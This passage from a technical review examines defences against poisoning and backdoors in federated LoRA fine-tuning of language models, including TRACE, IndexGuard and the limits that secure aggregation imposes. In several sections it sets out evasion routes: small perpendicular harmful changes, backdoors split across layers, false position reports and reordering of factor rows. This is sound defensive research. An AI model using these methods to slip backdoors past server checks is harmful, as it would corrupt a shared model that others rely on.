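Factor ambiguity affects added noise, although it doesn't affect any of these rules. In *PRISM*, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied private training, which clips gradients and adds noise to protect the data. They proved that when noise is added to both factors, rescaling the factors can make the noise in their product arbitrarily large, even though the product without noise stays the same. PRISM therefore clips and adds noise to changes in the product. A server that adds noise to weaken backdoors would have the same reason to add it to changes in the product.

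### Cross terms escape a check of each client

Under separate averaging, the shared update also contains products that no client submitted. Suppose nine clients send (b, a) = (0.1, 1) and the tenth sends (10, 0.01). Each client's product is 0.1, so the products all have the same norm and the distance between any two is zero. But the averages of b and a are 1.09 and 0.901, and their product is 0.98, almost ten times any client's product.

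The server must therefore check the averaged product too. If every client's product has a norm of at most 0.1, so does their exact average, so any higher norm in the averaged product comes from cross terms. The server can look for the malicious client by leaving out one client at a time. The norm falls to 0.1 without the tenth client but rises to about 1.07 without any other. A norm check misses cross terms that change only the direction, so the server can also use the trace formulas to measure the distance between the separate and exact averages. Honest clients produce some distance as well, so this test needs a threshold.

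*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence with this gap. The server computes the change in each client's product and feeds it to a neural network that learns which clients resemble one another. Clients that fit the pattern poorly, or whose position has shifted since the last round, get less weight. The server then applies those weights to the A and B matrices separately, so it never checks the cross terms.

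On two text classification tasks with two small language models, the defence was 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best of Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and FLTrust, which compares clients' updates with one trained on the server's own clean data. The tests compared whole detectors, so they don't show how much checking products helped.

### Small changes in ordinary directions

A malicious client can also send a product that looks normal because it contains only a small harmful change. Suppose the client trains honestly, then adds a harmful change that is perpendicular to its honest update and a fifth as long. The total is 2% longer than the honest update and has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. Averaged over ten clients, the harmful change moves the shared model by 2% of an honest update's length each round. After 50 rounds in the same direction, the model has moved by the full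 length of an honest update, unless honest training has undone some of the change.

Honest clients may differ from each other much more than this. *Lorica* (2025) reports that, in a design with a frozen A, a malicious client's model overlapped with the models of some honest clients that had unusual data, and that excluding drifted models could exclude those honest models too. *LEAN* (2026) avoids the difficulty by assuming that every client is honest.

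A server can learn more from inner products if it has examples to compare with. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tested this on centralised fine-tuning. For each of four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they trained reference adapters on harmful answers, on refusals and on ordinary tasks. Their method, TRACE, scores an unknown adapter by whether its product is closer to the harmful references or to the others. TRACE needs only the inner products, summed over all layers.

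The table compares TRACE with the norm of the product alone. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test | AUROC, norm alone | AUROC, TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data as the references | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Same prompts, harmful answers or refusals | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Harmful data from a different dataset | 0.64 | 1.00 |
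| Entirely new data | 0.70 | 1.00 |

TRACE also distinguished harmful adapters from benign ones when only 5% of the training examples were harmful, with an AUROC of 0.995. So the direction of a product can reveal a small amount of openly harmful training that its size does not reveal.

Backdoors were much harder to detect. Bao and colleagues trained adapters to give toxic answers when a rare word appeared in the prompt. TRACE's AUROC was 0.23, so it usually rated the backdoored adapters as less harmful than the clean ones. Adding references with the same backdoor raised the average to 0.72, ranging from 0.56 on OLMo to 0.99 on Qwen. A server would seldom have examples of the attacker's backdoor. It might also need new references during training because the shared model changes every round.

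### Effects spread over several layers

An attacker can also spread its change across many layers so that none of them looks unusual. A small but consistent deviation is easier to notice if the server adds up each client's distances over all layers before comparing clients, as FedGraph does with the factors.

But a sum of this kind contains no term that depends on two layers together. Suppose an early layer adds a faint signal when the trigger is present, and a later layer turns that signal into the attacker's answer. The backdoor needs both changes, but the sum counts them as small and unrelated. The server would have to run the model to observe their combined effect, and ordinary test prompts wouldn't reveal it because they wouldn't contain the trigger.

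### Secure aggregation

Because the server receives only sums, secure aggregation rules out all these checks on individual clients, as well as some ways of combining adapters:

| Method | What the server has to receive | Fits secure aggregation? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate averaging (FedIT) | Sum of the A's and sum of the B's | Yes |
| Frozen factor (FFA-LoRA) | Sum of the B's | Yes |
| Zero-padding | Sums of the padded matrices | Yes, if the weights don't depend on the hidden matrices |
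| Stacking (FLoRA) | Every client's A and B | No |
| SVD-based (FlexLoRA) | Every client's A and B | Not as designed |
| Residual correction (FedEx-LoRA) | Every client's A and B | Not as designed |

Stacking can't work with masks, because the server sees each client's matrices in a separate block of the stack. FlexLoRA and FedEx-LoRA need only the sum of the clients' matrix products, but the server can't calculate it from the sums of the factors. Each client could compute its own product and send it masked, but it would then upload 16.8 million numbers per layer instead of 131,072. Sefora's random compressions of the product are smaller and can be summed.

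Even methods that need only sums can expose a client's update in a dimension that no other client trains. In *Federated Sketching LoRA* (2025), each pair of clients shares masks only for the columns of B that both train, so a column that only one client trains has no mask.

With separate averaging, the server can still check the product of the two averages. It may notice that something is wrong, but it can't leave out one client at a time to find the cause. It also can't calculate the exact average, so it doesn't know how much of the result comes from cross terms.

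Cryptographic proofs could enforce a limit on the norm of each hidden product. They would be simplest with a frozen A whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1, because they would only need to cover the norm of B. If both factors were hidden, a proof would have to cover the whole trace formula. Li and colleagues also describe protocols in which two or three servers compare updates without any server having access to a full update, but these work only if the servers don't collude.

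Much of the privacy research does not cover malicious clients. *SHE-LoRA* (2025), for example, encrypts part of each adapter but assumes that all participants follow the protocol.

### IndexGuard: comparing positions instead of values

IndexGuard, presented at ICML 2026 by Dogani and colleagues, tries to find attackers before secure aggregation starts. Each client lists the positions in its A and B matrices that changed most during local training, without giving the values. The server calculates the share of listed positions that each pair of clients has in common and groups similar clients. It treats the largest group as honest and excludes a smaller group if its members' lists overlap unusually strongly. Only the remaining clients take part in secure aggregation.

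Like FedGraph, the method relies on attackers agreeing with one another more than honest clients do. The clients can also scramble the positions with a shared secret, so the server can count matches without learning which entries match.

The main experiments used 30 clients, six of them malicious, each with 5% of its data poisoned. On two classification tasks and two sets of instructions, IndexGuard classified between 98.2% and 100% of clients correctly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, it classified at least 95.4% correctly. Over 30 rounds, the attack success rate stayed low with the defence but approached 100% without it. Clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 89.5% on film reviews and from 69.0% to 65.1% on news. IndexGuard made each round about 0.1% longer for a 3-billion-parameter model.

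The published rule doesn't fully explain these results. In an example with nine attackers among 30 clients, the average overlap was 33.1% between attackers and 28.5% between honest clients. With two groups and the stated margin of five percentage points, the server would exclude the attackers only if their overlap exceeded the midpoint of the two averages by five points. Their overlap exceeds the midpoint by about two points, so the server would exclude nobody. Yet the paper reports perfect detection for the same type of attack and task, so those experiments presumably used a different rule or setting.

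IndexGuard also assumes that attackers are a minority and that there are at least two of them, because a lone client has no overlap within its group to measure. When attackers used different triggers, a modified rule classified 90% to 100% of clients correctly. But if the modified rule finds no suspicious group, it excludes the group least like the majority, so it could exclude honest clients in a round without attackers.

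The most serious assumption is that clients report their positions honestly. Dogani and colleagues tested attackers who replaced some of the positions typical of poisoned training with ones typical of clean training:

| Share of distinctive positions taken from poisoned training | Clients classified correctly | AUROC | ASR after 10 rounds, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.2% | 0.55 | 55.1% |
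| 30% | 77.7% | 0.69 | 62.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 1.00 | 82.4% |

If six of the 30 clients were malicious, as in the main experiments, calling every client honest would be 80% accurate. IndexGuard was less accurate than that in the first two rows. A false report doesn't change the adapter that the client uploads, so an attacker who lied only in the report might get the full effect of the backdoor. This casts doubt on Dogani and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker must choose between evading detection and attacking strongly.

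Dogani and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the reported positions match the client's update without revealing the update. A prototype took about four seconds to produce a proof and less than one to verify it, but the proof had only 32 private inputs, while a rank 8 adapter on the query and value matrices of LLaMA-2-7B has about 4.2 million entries. The server would also need to know that the client submits the same update for aggregation. Dogani and colleagues acknowledge that a correct proof doesn't show that the client trained on clean data.

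A client can also change the positions of its largest changes without lying, by reordering the rows of A and the matching columns of B, which leaves its product the same. Several attackers could each choose a different order to reduce their overlap. Like other disguises of the factors, reordering would weaken their attack under separate averaging, and it would be impossible if A were frozen.
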